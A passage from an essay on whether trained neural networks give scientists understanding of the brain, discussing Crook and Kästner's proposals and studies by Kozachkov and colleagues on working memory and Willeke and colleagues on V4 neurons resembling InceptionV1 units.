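and every factor equals 10, so $y$ is 27. Bob adds the first two factors and predicts 20. Alice should get 26 without the fifth factor, but a slip in her arithmetic gives her 25. If the third factor doubles, $y$ rises by 7. Alice can see roughly what will happen, while Bob predicts no change at all.

The example shows that an accurate model *can* give more understanding even if its user grasps only part of it. But Alice knows which factor each term stands for, and scientists lack that knowledge about the parts of a trained network. Crook and Kästner accept that whether complex models actually deepen understanding is an empirical question.

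Scientists can sometimes learn from neural networks without interpreting them. Leo Kozachkov and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether brief changes in the strength of connections between neurons help the brain hold something in mind. They trained some networks with this mechanism and others without it. Both kinds coped with distractions, but the performance of those with the mechanism fell less when connections were removed, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. The researchers had built in the difference between the two kinds, so they did not need to know what the individual weights meant.

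For other questions, Crook and Kästner recommend investigating how the network works. Researchers would train it on a task that animals also perform, compare its behaviour with the animals' behaviour, and apply interpretability methods to it. They would then use the findings to form hypotheses about the brain and test these with ordinary experiments. This plan requires both the understanding of the model that Räz and Beisbart ask for and the outside evidence that Sullivan asks for.

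Konstantin Willeke and colleagues (2023) have taken some of these steps. They found groups of neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, that respond to patterns such as fur, grids and eye-like shapes. Many resembled units that Olah's team had found in the image classifier InceptionV1. Nobody had designed that network as a model of the brain, so the resemblance could be superficial. Willeke and colleagues suggested using such networks to predict how V4 neurons respond to boundaries between colours, and testing the predictions in live animals.
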